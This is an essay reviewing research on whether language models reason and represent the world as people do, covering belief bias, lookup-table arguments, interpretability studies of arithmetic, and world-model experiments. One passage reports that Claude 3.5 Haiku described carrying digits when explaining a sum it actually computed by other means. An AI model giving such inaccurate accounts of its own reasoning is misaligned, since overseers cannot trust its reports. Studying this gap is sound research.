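Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied how larger models represent judgements of validity. They used 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 pairs of premises, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it labelled every valid argument with a true conclusion as valid, but only 61 per cent of those with false conclusions. It correctly rejected 98 per cent of invalid arguments with false conclusions but only 67.5 per cent of those with true ones.

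Bertolazzi and colleagues took a model's average internal activity when it judged an argument valid and subtracted the average when it judged one invalid. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that points from "invalid" to "valid". They found a direction from "false" to "true" in the same way, by having the model judge single statements. Similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the two models they examined most closely, the validity and truth directions had an average similarity of about 0.5 to 0.6. The similarity between the validity direction and one for harmlessness, which they used as a control, was much lower.

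This overlap affected the models' answers. Adding the truth direction to a model's activity while it judged an argument could change its answer from "invalid" to "valid", and adding the validity direction while it judged a statement could change "false" to "true". Models whose two directions were more alike also tended to show more belief bias.

Bertolazzi and colleagues then tried to separate the two judgements. They calculated the difference between Qwen2.5-32B's average activity when judging arguments and when judging statements, then added 1.5 times that difference to its activity while it judged syllogisms. Its belief bias fell from 34.8 points to 7.2. But its overall accuracy rose by less than a point, so it must have become worse at the easy arguments, where belief had been helping it.

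Having the models write out their reasoning worked better. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 81.6 to 94.6 per cent and its bias fell to 9.6 points. The newer Qwen3-14B's bias fell from 21.3 points to 1.4. The validity and truth directions overlapped about as much as before, so writing out the steps probably helps the models avoid the confusion without removing it.

Reasoning step by step doesn't always correct a model's bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often reasoned step by step towards the same biased answer and gave apparently logical explanations for it. The experiment allowed at most 512 tokens for the reasoning and the answer, which may be too few for some models.

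Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that the confusion comes from the training text, where valid arguments usually have true premises. A model trained on few valid arguments about false things, such as walking whales, gets little practice in separating "this follows" from "this is true". They haven't tested this, but it fits the view that a model can develop belief bias without copying people's mistakes.

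### More human or more logical?

Some evidence suggests that models commit human-like fallacies more often as they improve. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023) tested three generations of OpenAI models on 61 problems in logic, probability and decision-making. GPT-3 produced such fallacies on 18 per cent of the problems, GPT-3.5 on 33 per cent and GPT-4 on 34 per cent. But GPT-4 was much better than GPT-3 at recognising correct conclusions supplied in the question.

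Koralus and Wang-Maścianica explain this with a theory that good and bad human reasoning come from the same process. People treat a premise as raising a question and look for the quickest answer. If they are told that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet, they conclude that she is clever. This doesn't follow, because she might be tall, athletic and quiet. The same habit gives the right answer in many ordinary cases, so on this theory a model could learn the fallacy from examples of good reasoning.

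A larger study gives the idea only partial support. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, gave 38 models 383 new problems based on this theory and asked what, if anything, followed. In models that users rated more highly overall, a larger share of the errors were human-like fallacies, though the relationship was moderate. These models weren't more accurate on the problems and didn't clearly commit more fallacies in total. Swapping the order of the premises prevented many of the fallacies, as it does with people. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, half of the fallacies became correct answers.

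Richardson and colleagues chose problems where the theory predicts a mistake, so their results are weak evidence of how often models make mistakes in general. "Human-like" here means that an answer matches the theory's prediction. The researchers didn't give the 383 problems to people.

More recent models trained to reason at length seem to judge arguments less like people do. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) compared four open-weight reasoning models with three models that lacked this training, using 200 short arguments. Formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers on some of them. In standard logic, for instance, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. So from "2 + 2 isn't 5", it follows that if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. Hardly anyone would accept this argument in everyday reasoning,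 but the reasoning models nearly always did.

The reasoning models were almost perfect where logic and everyday judgement agreed. Where logic and everyday judgement differed, models without the special training often came closer to everyday judgement, as long as they wrote out their steps. This held even when both kinds of model came from the same base model, which suggests that post-training is the cause. Telling the reasoning models to judge by common sense moved their answers only part of the way towards everyday judgement. Ozeki and colleagues based their standard of everyday judgement on research and specialists and did not survey people about these arguments. Few readers would dispute the example about the car, though.

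A model can be less humanlike without being less biased. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models on other well-known human biases and found that most of their errors went in the opposite direction from people's. The main exception was anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. The reasoning models were no less biased overall than similar models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only 30 problems.

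The best models are getting better at syllogisms. PaLM 2 got about three-quarters of the solvable ones right in 2023, and several later models get nearly all syllogisms right, including invalid ones and those that conflict with belief. These later models no longer resemble the people in Eisape and colleagues' data, who were right about half the time. But much of this improvement probably comes from post-training.

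The best evidence about prediction comes from models that had learned only to predict text, such as PaLM 2 and GPT-2 Medium. They learned methods of inference that work only some of the time, along with a human-like tendency to confuse what follows from the premises with what is true. To test whether a newer model could also match people's answers, researchers would have to ask it what most people would conclude about the artists and chemists, as well as what follows from the premises. A model that understood both the logic and how people reason would give different answers to the two questions.

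## Could a system make the same predictions by a different process?

GPT-2 Medium can complete some syllogisms by suppressing the term that occurs in both premises, a method that logicians probably don't use. In principle, a machine could give every answer that a person would give without doing any reasoning. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

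### A machine with a reply to everything

Block imagines an hour-long Turing test in which the judge and the machine take turns typing one sentence at a time. Typing speed and English vocabulary are limited, so the number of possible conversations is huge but finite. A large and clever team of programmers lists every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. To keep the machine's personality consistent, they might write its replies as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

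The machine is just a search program. When the judge types a sentence, the program finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge answers, the program finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random and types its fourth, and so on for the rest of the hour.

This machine has a sensible reply to anything the judge could type, so it would count as intelligent if intelligence were just the capacity to reply sensibly. But Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun in advance. Block compares it to a man who seems brilliant for playing two chess grandmasters at once, until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

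Block considers the machine unintelligent because it only matches sentences and copies them out. It doesn't matter to him that the replies came from people. In a footnote, he says the machine would be equally unintelligent if its list had arisen by a cosmic accident. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism.

A predictor's output can be evidence that it reasons as people do, but can't settle the matter, because the question is about its processing. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, defends judging by output, since the judge in a Turing test sees nothing else and we don't decide whether other people are intelligent by checking how their neurons fire. This is a fair description of how we judge, but we would surely change our minds about Aunt Bertha if we found the list inside her. Rapaport himself doesn't claim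 that internal processing is unimportant.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) has a better objection in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models Aunt Bertha's mind. Another program could then run it on every possible conversation and store the replies, so no team would have to think them up. Programmers speed up software in much the same way, by working out answers in advance. McDermott argues that if we would credit the original program with thoughts, we can't just assume the stored version has none, because it is the same program after optimisation.

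This makes it less obvious that Block's machine is unintelligent, but it doesn't make the machine's process any more like Bertha's. In McDermott's version, the reasoning happens while the table is being filled, not during the conversation.

### The size of the table

A table for predicting text would be like Shannon's list of guesses, but with a probability for each possible next character. With his 27 symbols, the number of texts that are 1,000 characters long is

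27¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³¹

and 1,000 characters is only about half a page. Most of these texts are gibberish, which a table could leave out. If English has an entropy of about 1 bit per character, as Mahoney estimated, the number of plausible texts of this length is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how long a conversation a lookup table could handle if it filled the universe. He generously allowed one bit per Planck volume, a region about 10⁻³⁵ metres across, which gives roughly 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. He assumed that speech carries about 17 bits per second (200 words a minute at 5 bits per word), so the table would run out after 37 seconds of conversation, or about 120 words.

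Even this limit is too generous, because a signal would take billions of years to cross the table and return with a reply. When Shieber required the signals to arrive in time, the limit fell to 27 seconds of conversation. A table with a radius of one mile, storing a more realistic terabit per cubic centimetre, would cover less than 6 seconds.

Making the universe ten times wider would add only 0.6 seconds to Shieber's 37 seconds of conversation, because the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) treats this growth as the real objection to the table, since it distinguishes a method that works only in principle from one that a physical system could use.

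Actual language models are nowhere near these limits. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. There are 7.6 trillion possible strings of nine characters, so GPT-3 couldn't store even one bit for each of them. If it stored one bit for each plausible English string instead, and English carries 1 bit of information per character, it would run out of room once the strings were about 41 characters long.

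A model this small can't store a separate answer for every possible text, so it has to use the same stored material for many different texts, including new ones. Gwern made the same argument about sums. A lookup table can't handle new cases this way. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that goes up to 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12.

The argument is limited because a model can memorise many common phrases and famous passages and still have room for other things. It shows that a good predictor of new text must generalise, but not how widely each generalisation applies.

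### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

Block had anticipated the objection about size. He roughly estimated 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, based on 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ sensible choices for each. He replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition of intelligence, and a definition fails if anything could satisfy it without being intelligent. He added that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the list could fit in a space the size of a human head.

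McDermott says Copeland and Proudfoot answered that Turing never offered a definition. On their reading, he claimed only that a machine that did well in his game would in fact be thinking, and an impossible machine is not a counterexample to that claim.

Block's table similarly shows that we can conceive of a perfect predictor that doesn't reason. But Gwern and Sutskever were talking about programs trained on a computer, and no such program could be the table. For their purposes, Shieber's calculation is a sufficient reply.

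Block mentions in passing a smaller machine that more seriously challenges the idea that matching people's predictions requires human knowledge and reasoning. People in an hour-long test would misread sentences, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people could combine a modest number of stored conversations with simple tricks. Block was thinking of Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning a stock question about them. He admits that such tricks only postpone the point at which the table of conversations becomes too big. Still, a predictor made of memorised phrases and shallow tricks might well match people's average score, though probably not their score on every text.

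Some people have tried to exclude the table by adding a condition about size. McDermott reports that Dowe and Hajek wanted any machine taking the Turing test to be reasonably small, so that it would have to compress its information about the world. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns the idea into a score. For a table with m entries of b bits each, the score is

log₂ m / (m × b)

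which shrinks as the table grows. A table of replies to every 100-word conversation, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a score of about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Block thinks that anyone who adds such a condition has conceded his point, because the condition concerns what happens inside the machine. He also doubts that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. His example is a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the movement of every particle in your body. Its task doesn't grow exponentially as the conversation goes on, since it keeps solving the same equations. Block thinks this computer would be calculating particle movements rather than doing philosophy, but he says he lacks the space to argue for this properly.

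The particle computer is a weaker counterexample to the claim about prediction than the table is. Whether or not it thinks, it contains a complete description of your brain, and so all your information. It reaches your answer by calculating everything your brain does, including every step of your reasoning.

### Adding 36 and 59

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research on the insides of language models has made it "increasingly untenable" to see them as real versions of Block's machine. But a model that isn't a lookup table may still work differently from people. Addition is a good place to look for differences, because most of us learned a definite method at school. To add 36 and 59, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and add 1, 3 and 5 to get 9.

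Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this sum. They built a simplified copy of the model out of "features", units of activity that each tend to respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9. They followed how one feature influenced another, then checked the most important links by changing the activity of the original model.

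Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two paths at once. One path estimates the total, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a number near 92. The other path finds only the last digit, using a memorised entry in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a total ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Haiku how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1, but the same features had produced the 95 in that conversation too. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes. Its explanations imitate those in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1, so a model's description of its reasoning is poor evidence of the process it used. Rapaport asks whether this kind of explanation resembles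 the stories that some split-brain patients invent to explain their own odd behaviour.

Haiku also uses its last-digit lookup table when the text contains no explicit sum. The entry for numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active while Haiku read a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, the year that came next in the citation. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed to 1998. So Haiku can detect that a date depends on a sum, and it does that sum with the same parts it uses for arithmetic.

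Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something stranger in three other models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right. Inside them, each number a has a position on a line and on several circles, which Kantamneni and Tegmark describe with

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

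Each circle works like a clock with T hours. On the ten-hour clock, the hand points to 6 for 36 and to 9 for 59. Moving the hand forward nine hours from 6 takes it past the top to 5, the last digit of 36 + 59. The 100-hour clock gives the position of the whole sum, and the two-hour clock shows whether it is odd or even. The line and circles together form a sort of helix.

To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers gave a model a sum, then replaced its activity on the first number with the helix position of a new number. The model's output shifted towards the answer to the new sum. At the most effective layer in GPT-J, the shift was about 86 per cent as large as when they copied in the model's real activity for the new number. In GPT-J, some attention heads bring the two numbers together, the middle layers combine them into a helix position for the sum, and later layers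 turn that position into an answer.

Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that combines the two positions. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b. Their evidence was weaker for Llama than for the other two models, and they accept that the clocks may be one method among several. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues instead that models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Each heuristic belongs to particular neurons and favours answers of a certain kind, such as those between 4 and 6.

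These accounts may describe similar processes. A ten-hour clock gives the last digit, as Haiku's last-digit path does, and a position on a line could give the rough size. But the studies examined different models, so this is only a guess. Carrying isn't entirely absent from language models. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) found that when models add several long numbers, their internal states cluster by the next digit of the answer, and within each cluster by the amount carried into that digit.

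People don't always use the school method. To add 36 and 59, many of us would add 60 to 36 and take away 1. In *Decade effects in mental addition*, Neth and Payne asked adults to add lists of numbers in their heads, and built their analysis around pairs that make a round total, such as 7 and 3. So there is no single human process for a model to share, and Haiku's method of combining a rough size with an exact last digit isn't obviously less human than a calculator's.

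### Where the methods come apart

Different methods can give the same answers to easy sums but different answers to hard ones. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested leading models on increasingly long numbers, and all of them eventually did badly. In one common kind of error, the model shifts a whole number sideways, so the wrong digits line up. In another, it gets a borderline carry wrong, for instance by carrying a 1 when the digits add up to only 9. Together, these two kinds accounted for 87.9 per cent of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9 per cent of those by GPT-5.

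The mistakes on borderline carries largely fitted a fixed chance of error, p, per carry. These errors add up, like small errors in a long text, so the chance of getting all n carries right is (1 − p)ⁿ. A method that estimates whether to carry might confuse 9 with 10, though people get carries wrong too. The sideways shifts look less human. They often recur at regular intervals as the numbers get longer, perhaps because some models read several digits as one token.

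A model may also switch methods. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found that a simple formula predicted how two models' accuracy in addition fell as the numbers got longer, but the formula failed completely for a Gemini Pro model. When the prompt made that model work through the digits by a fixed procedure, the formula fitted. Gemini Pro had probably been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

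These failures matter to the comparison only where people would do better. People make many mistakes when adding two long numbers in their heads but usually get the sum right with a pencil, and published text contains many sums done with pencils or calculators. A model that matched people on every text would have to handle those sums too. It could do so by carrying digits or by using a more accurate version of its current method.

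### From Dallas to Austin

In other cases, models seem to take the steps that a person would. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first. The model might have taken this step too, or it might have learned to associate Dallas and "capital" directly with Austin.

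Features for Texas became active and helped produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Then they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar sentence about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the original sentence still mentioned Dallas.

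This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, but Haiku also took a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin at the same time. The example is also favourable. Lindsey and colleagues say their methods give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the sentences they try, and even then the methods capture only a small part of what the model does.

Other research suggests that models often combine facts less reliably. A model may have learned that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, yet fail when a question requires both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews evidence that in such cases the model often retrieves the linking fact correctly, but its later layers don't use it. Models can also answer some of these questions by direct association, without combining the facts, which can hide the problem. *Opening the Black Box*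 (2026), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three after researchers removed such questions.

Even when a model has all the intermediate facts, they may not appear in the order a person would use them. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that, at the last word of a question, later facts in the chain are often easier to detect than earlier ones, even in a model's early layers. If the question asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, this would mean that Austin was easier to detect than Texas. The paper suggests that the whole context helps the model recall each fact, so it doesn't have to finish recalling one before starting on the next. People may do this too with familiar facts, since a Texan asked the same question would hardly need to think of Texas before answering Austin.

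### What a limit on size leaves open

Block's table could give all the same answers as a person without representing the fact that Dallas is in Texas. Thousands of its entries would agree with that fact, but each would be stored separately. If the border moved and Dallas became part of Oklahoma, somebody would have to find and rewrite them all. A person would only need to learn that Dallas was now in Oklahoma to answer questions about the city's governor, capital and taxes differently.

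A compact predictor is more likely to resemble a person, because storing a fact once and using it in many places saves space. Haiku seems to do this with Texas and with the last digits of sums. The limit on size therefore supports the view that a predictor that does well on every text will share much of people's information. The support is only partial, because the direct path from Dallas to Austin shows that a model can also have room for shortcuts.

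Saving space is a much weaker reason to use a human process. The school method, Haiku's two paths and the clocks all give 95 and take up far less space than a table of every possible sum. Which one a model learns probably depends on how it reads numbers, how many layers it has and which method happens to emerge first in training. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which one it learned.

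A process can differ from ours and still be intelligent. A model that adds by turning clocks is still adding, even if no person has ever added that way. Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, and then discover that their minds work quite differently from ours. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that they aren't intelligent. His argument rules out intelligence in processes as simple as looking up a stored reply, but not in many others.

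## Do accurate predictors learn how the world works?

Language models are trained on text about things like cities, planets and bees, without any contact with the things themselves. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained this way can't learn what words mean. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, retells their thought experiment. Two people on land exchange messages through an undersea cable, and an intelligent octopus taps the signals. It eventually learns the patterns well enough to send its own messages, which the people mistake for human ones. But it doesn't know what the messages are about, and Bender and Koller think it would fail to pass as human once the questions became more complicated.

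This argument combines a claim about meaning with a claim about performance. According to *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023), Bender and Koller define meaning as the link between words and what a speaker intends by them, and the octopus lacks the sensory experience that goes with those intentions. On that definition, even flawless predictions wouldn't show that the octopus understood anything. But if the octopus would eventually give itself away, a machine trained only on text must predict some texts worse than people do, which researchers can test.

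Mahoney, by contrast, thinks that words can teach anything a verbal test could detect, as in his example of the blind person and the blue sky. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) similarly argues that text is enough for structural knowledge, although acting in the world also takes motor skills.

Mahoney's claim seems right in principle, but it assumes that somebody has written the fact down, or written enough for a reader to work it out. People don't often write down what everyone can see. Mahoney leaves open whether a program could learn to model language from raw text alone.

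In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. All ten answers were correct: the ball on the box. When they asked the same question about a sphere and a cube, eight out of ten answers were that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier.

Yildirim and Paul call the ability to give good answers across many tasks "instrumental knowledge" and contrast it with "worldly knowledge", which a person uses when they answer by picturing how the ball would roll. GPT-4 may have compared how plausible the two phrases sounded, a method that works for common phrases and fails for rarer ones. Two questions to one model are weak evidence, but they show why a right answer doesn't establish that a model has the underlying information in a form it can use for other tasks.

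### A board inside the model

It's hard to check whether a model has an accurate picture of the whole world, so researchers have trained models on small artificial worlds whose rules they know. The researchers look for a world model, an internal representation of the states and rules of what the text describes.

The best-known experiment uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of the squares played, with no information about colours, the board or which squares were neighbours.

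On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorisation can't explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small separate network, to predict the state of each square from the model's internal activity. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of the squares, compared with about a quarter on an untrained model. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activity until the probe's output showed one disc as the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

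*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the model stored the board simply, as "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty. Simpler probes had previously failed, which had suggested that the model stored the board in a complicated way. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on the game all learned similar features of the board.

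So learning to predict a list of moves can produce a representation of something that isn't in the list. Yildirim and Paul think it's unclear how far this extends to ordinary text. Othello is a small world that the training data covers densely, and every square has its own token. The evidence they review is weaker for models trained on ordinary language. In one study, the similarity between a model's representations of colour words correlated at only about 0.2 with how similar the colours look to people.

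### Good directions from a bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions based on taxi rides in Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. The models produced a legal next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route.

But the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the models' directions looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. The models also did badly when forced to make detours.

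The same streets lead away from a corner however a taxi reached it, so a model with a good map should treat two routes to that corner alike. In a follow-up study, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a standard model whose complete routes were valid 99.3 per cent of the time. They took pairs of routes that had reached the same corner with the same destination, and checked whether the model accepted a continuation of one as a continuation of the other. It did so only about 11 per cent of the time. When there was a 1 per cent chance of a random legal turn at each step, its success rate fell to 69 per cent. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead, with extra terms to keep its internal states consistent, raised these figures only to 14 and 73 per cent.

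This test is somewhat harsh. The model was trained on shortest routes, which never include a pointless turn, so a good predictor should give such turns a very low probability. But a taxi driver who knows the city can cope with a closed road. A model that can't has learned how the recorded routes usually go but only part of the city's map.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied the assumptions a trained model carries into a new task. Infinitely many rules fit any small set of examples, so a model's predictions beyond those examples reveal its assumptions. For example, if a model has learned that planets obey Newton's laws, it should make the same predictions for two planets with the same mass, position and velocity, even in a new task.

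They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would be next. When the transformer predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planets hadn't moved.

To test the model's assumptions, the researchers made 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the answer depended only on the true state of the system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They briefly trained a separate copy of the model further on each dataset and examined how it filled in the missing answers. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

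A more concrete test used gravity itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the model on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Then they trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best described its predictions. They did this for five different samples of systems and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. One of them was

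F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple comparison method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the same program to Newton's law all five times.

That comparison was partly unfair. A light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a sun, so it's hard to infer a planet's mass from its orbit. The researchers gave the mass to the comparison method but not to the model. But this can't explain all the failures. In the test on our own solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces so that a planet's mass didn't matter. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which noticeably move each other, and its implied law was still wrong.

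Vafa and colleagues also tested three general-purpose models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each was given 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt described the planet and its sun but didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the results were poor. Newton's law almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so they probably failed to connect it to the task. The test covered only five solar systems, and much newer models now exist.

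### Merging states that look alike

Vafa and colleagues suggest that a model may predict well but transfer badly because it merges different states that allow the same next tokens. They tested this on Othello and on a simpler world in which a walker moves along a row of five squares. The walker can't step off either end, but on the three middle squares it can move left, move right or stay put. A model that distinguishes squares only by which moves are legal now would treat those three as the same.

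Two findings fit this explanation. Models trained to draw the Othello board often drew boards that had mistakes but still allowed exactly the right next moves. In the transfer test, models were worse at telling two boards apart when the boards had the same legal moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.46 for those pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves.

Merging can't be the full explanation, though. A walker on the third square can take two steps right, while one on the fourth can take only one. A model that couldn't distinguish these squares would soon predict an illegal step, yet the models' top choices in this world were always legal. They must have been able to work out the position when it affected which steps were legal.

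A transformer can do this because it has access to every earlier move. It can recalculate whatever it needs for each token, so it doesn't have to keep an up-to-date picture of the world. Recurrent networks, an older design, have to carry everything they need forward in a single internal state. In the world of five squares, the transformer's assumptions matched the true positions less well than those of the recurrent and similar networks.

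*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a task that amounts to keeping a running total. With only the final answers to learn from, recurrent networks needed far fewer examples than transformers, which failed at all but the easiest versions. Transformers also tended to learn a separate method for each sequence length instead of one that worked for all lengths. So whether prediction produces a reusable world model depends partly on the design of the predictor.

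The 2025 study also contains evidence that the models had learned something useful about the world. The researchers gave them new tasks about the Othello board, such as saying which colour had more discs. A transformer first trained to predict moves got 95.6 per cent right on that task, while one trained from scratch got 75.4 per cent. The first transformer had evidently learned a lot about the board from predicting moves, even if it didn't treat the board as the natural starting point for a new task.

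Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test can only compare a model with a world model that somebody has already proposed. It can show that a model doesn't rely on Newton's laws, but not what it relies on instead.

### Kepler or Newton?

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from early 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced part of the failure to how the orbit model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made every bin a separate token. At the start of training, the model had no information about which bins were close together in space, and it never fully learned this. It represented the points of a circular orbit as four blurry clouds. The model therefore lacked the distance between a planet and its sun, which it needed to calculate gravity.

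Liu and colleagues gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added a little noise during training so that the models would learn to recover from small errors. Then they varied how many earlier positions a model could see, and used probes to look for two kinds of information. A score of 1 means that the probe could read the information perfectly:

| Positions the model could see | Size and shape of the ellipse | Gravitational force |
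|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | About 0.9 |
| 2 | About 0.9 | 0.999 |

Johannes Kepler found in the seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained why. When the models could see many of a planet's past positions, they seem to have worked like Kepler, fitting an ellipse to the orbit and following it. They seem to have calculated the force, as Newton did, when they could see only two positions, which are just enough to give the planet's location and velocity.

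The Keplerian models predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors than a force calculated from two. In this case, pressure to predict accurately led the models away from the deeper law. They had still learned something true about planets, but it can't be used to predict how a spacecraft moves when it fires its engine.

Liu and colleagues ran a simpler experiment than the one they were responding to. Every planet orbited the same sun, so the models never had to infer a mass. The researchers also relied on probes, which show that information is present in a model but not that the model uses it. They had to know about ellipses and forces already to look for them.

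Even systems built around a world model can succeed without an accurate one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied programs that learn to control simple simulated machines, such as a pendulum, partly by predicting the results of their own actions. Some did the task well even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one program, TD-MPC2, other parts had learned to compensate for the errors. When the researchers removed those parts, so that the program planned with its predictions alone, the versions that learned from images did much worse on two of the three machines.

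### Can prediction recover human concepts?

These experiments test whether models learn the physical rules behind their data. Another approach is to prove mathematically what a perfect predictor of human text would have to learn. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, assume that a writer has certain concepts in mind, such as a topic, a mood or a language, and that these concepts produce the text. They prove that under certain conditions a model's internal activity after reading a text x is approximately

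f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the writer had the combination of concepts c in mind, given the text x that the model has read. The brackets hold a list of the logarithms of these probabilities for all possible combinations. The fixed numbers in A and b mix and shift this list to give the model's activity.

This would be a strong result if the conditions held for real text. There are some technical ones, but three matter most:

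- The model's predictions match the true probabilities, which is the standard of a perfect match.
- The earlier text affects the next word only through the concepts.
- The text leaves almost no doubt about which concepts the writer had in mind.

No real model meets the first condition exactly. The second condition is doubtful because writers often repeat an exact name or phrase, and a name or phrase isn't a concept in the ordinary sense.

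The researchers tried to check the third condition on real models. They estimated the remaining doubt on a scale from 0 to 1, where the theorem needs a value close to 0. The estimate was above 0.74 in 95 per cent of cases. They describe the test as small and the estimate as only a rough substitute for the quantity in the theorem, but the result hardly supports the claim that real models meet the condition.

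Their other experiments are more encouraging. They used 27 pairs of contrasting ideas, such as male and female or English and French. In several families of models, each contrast corresponded to its own direction in the model's internal activity, as the theorem implies. But many of the pairs were simple, such as a noun and its plural. A model could represent all of them and still have learned very little about how planets move or where streets lead.

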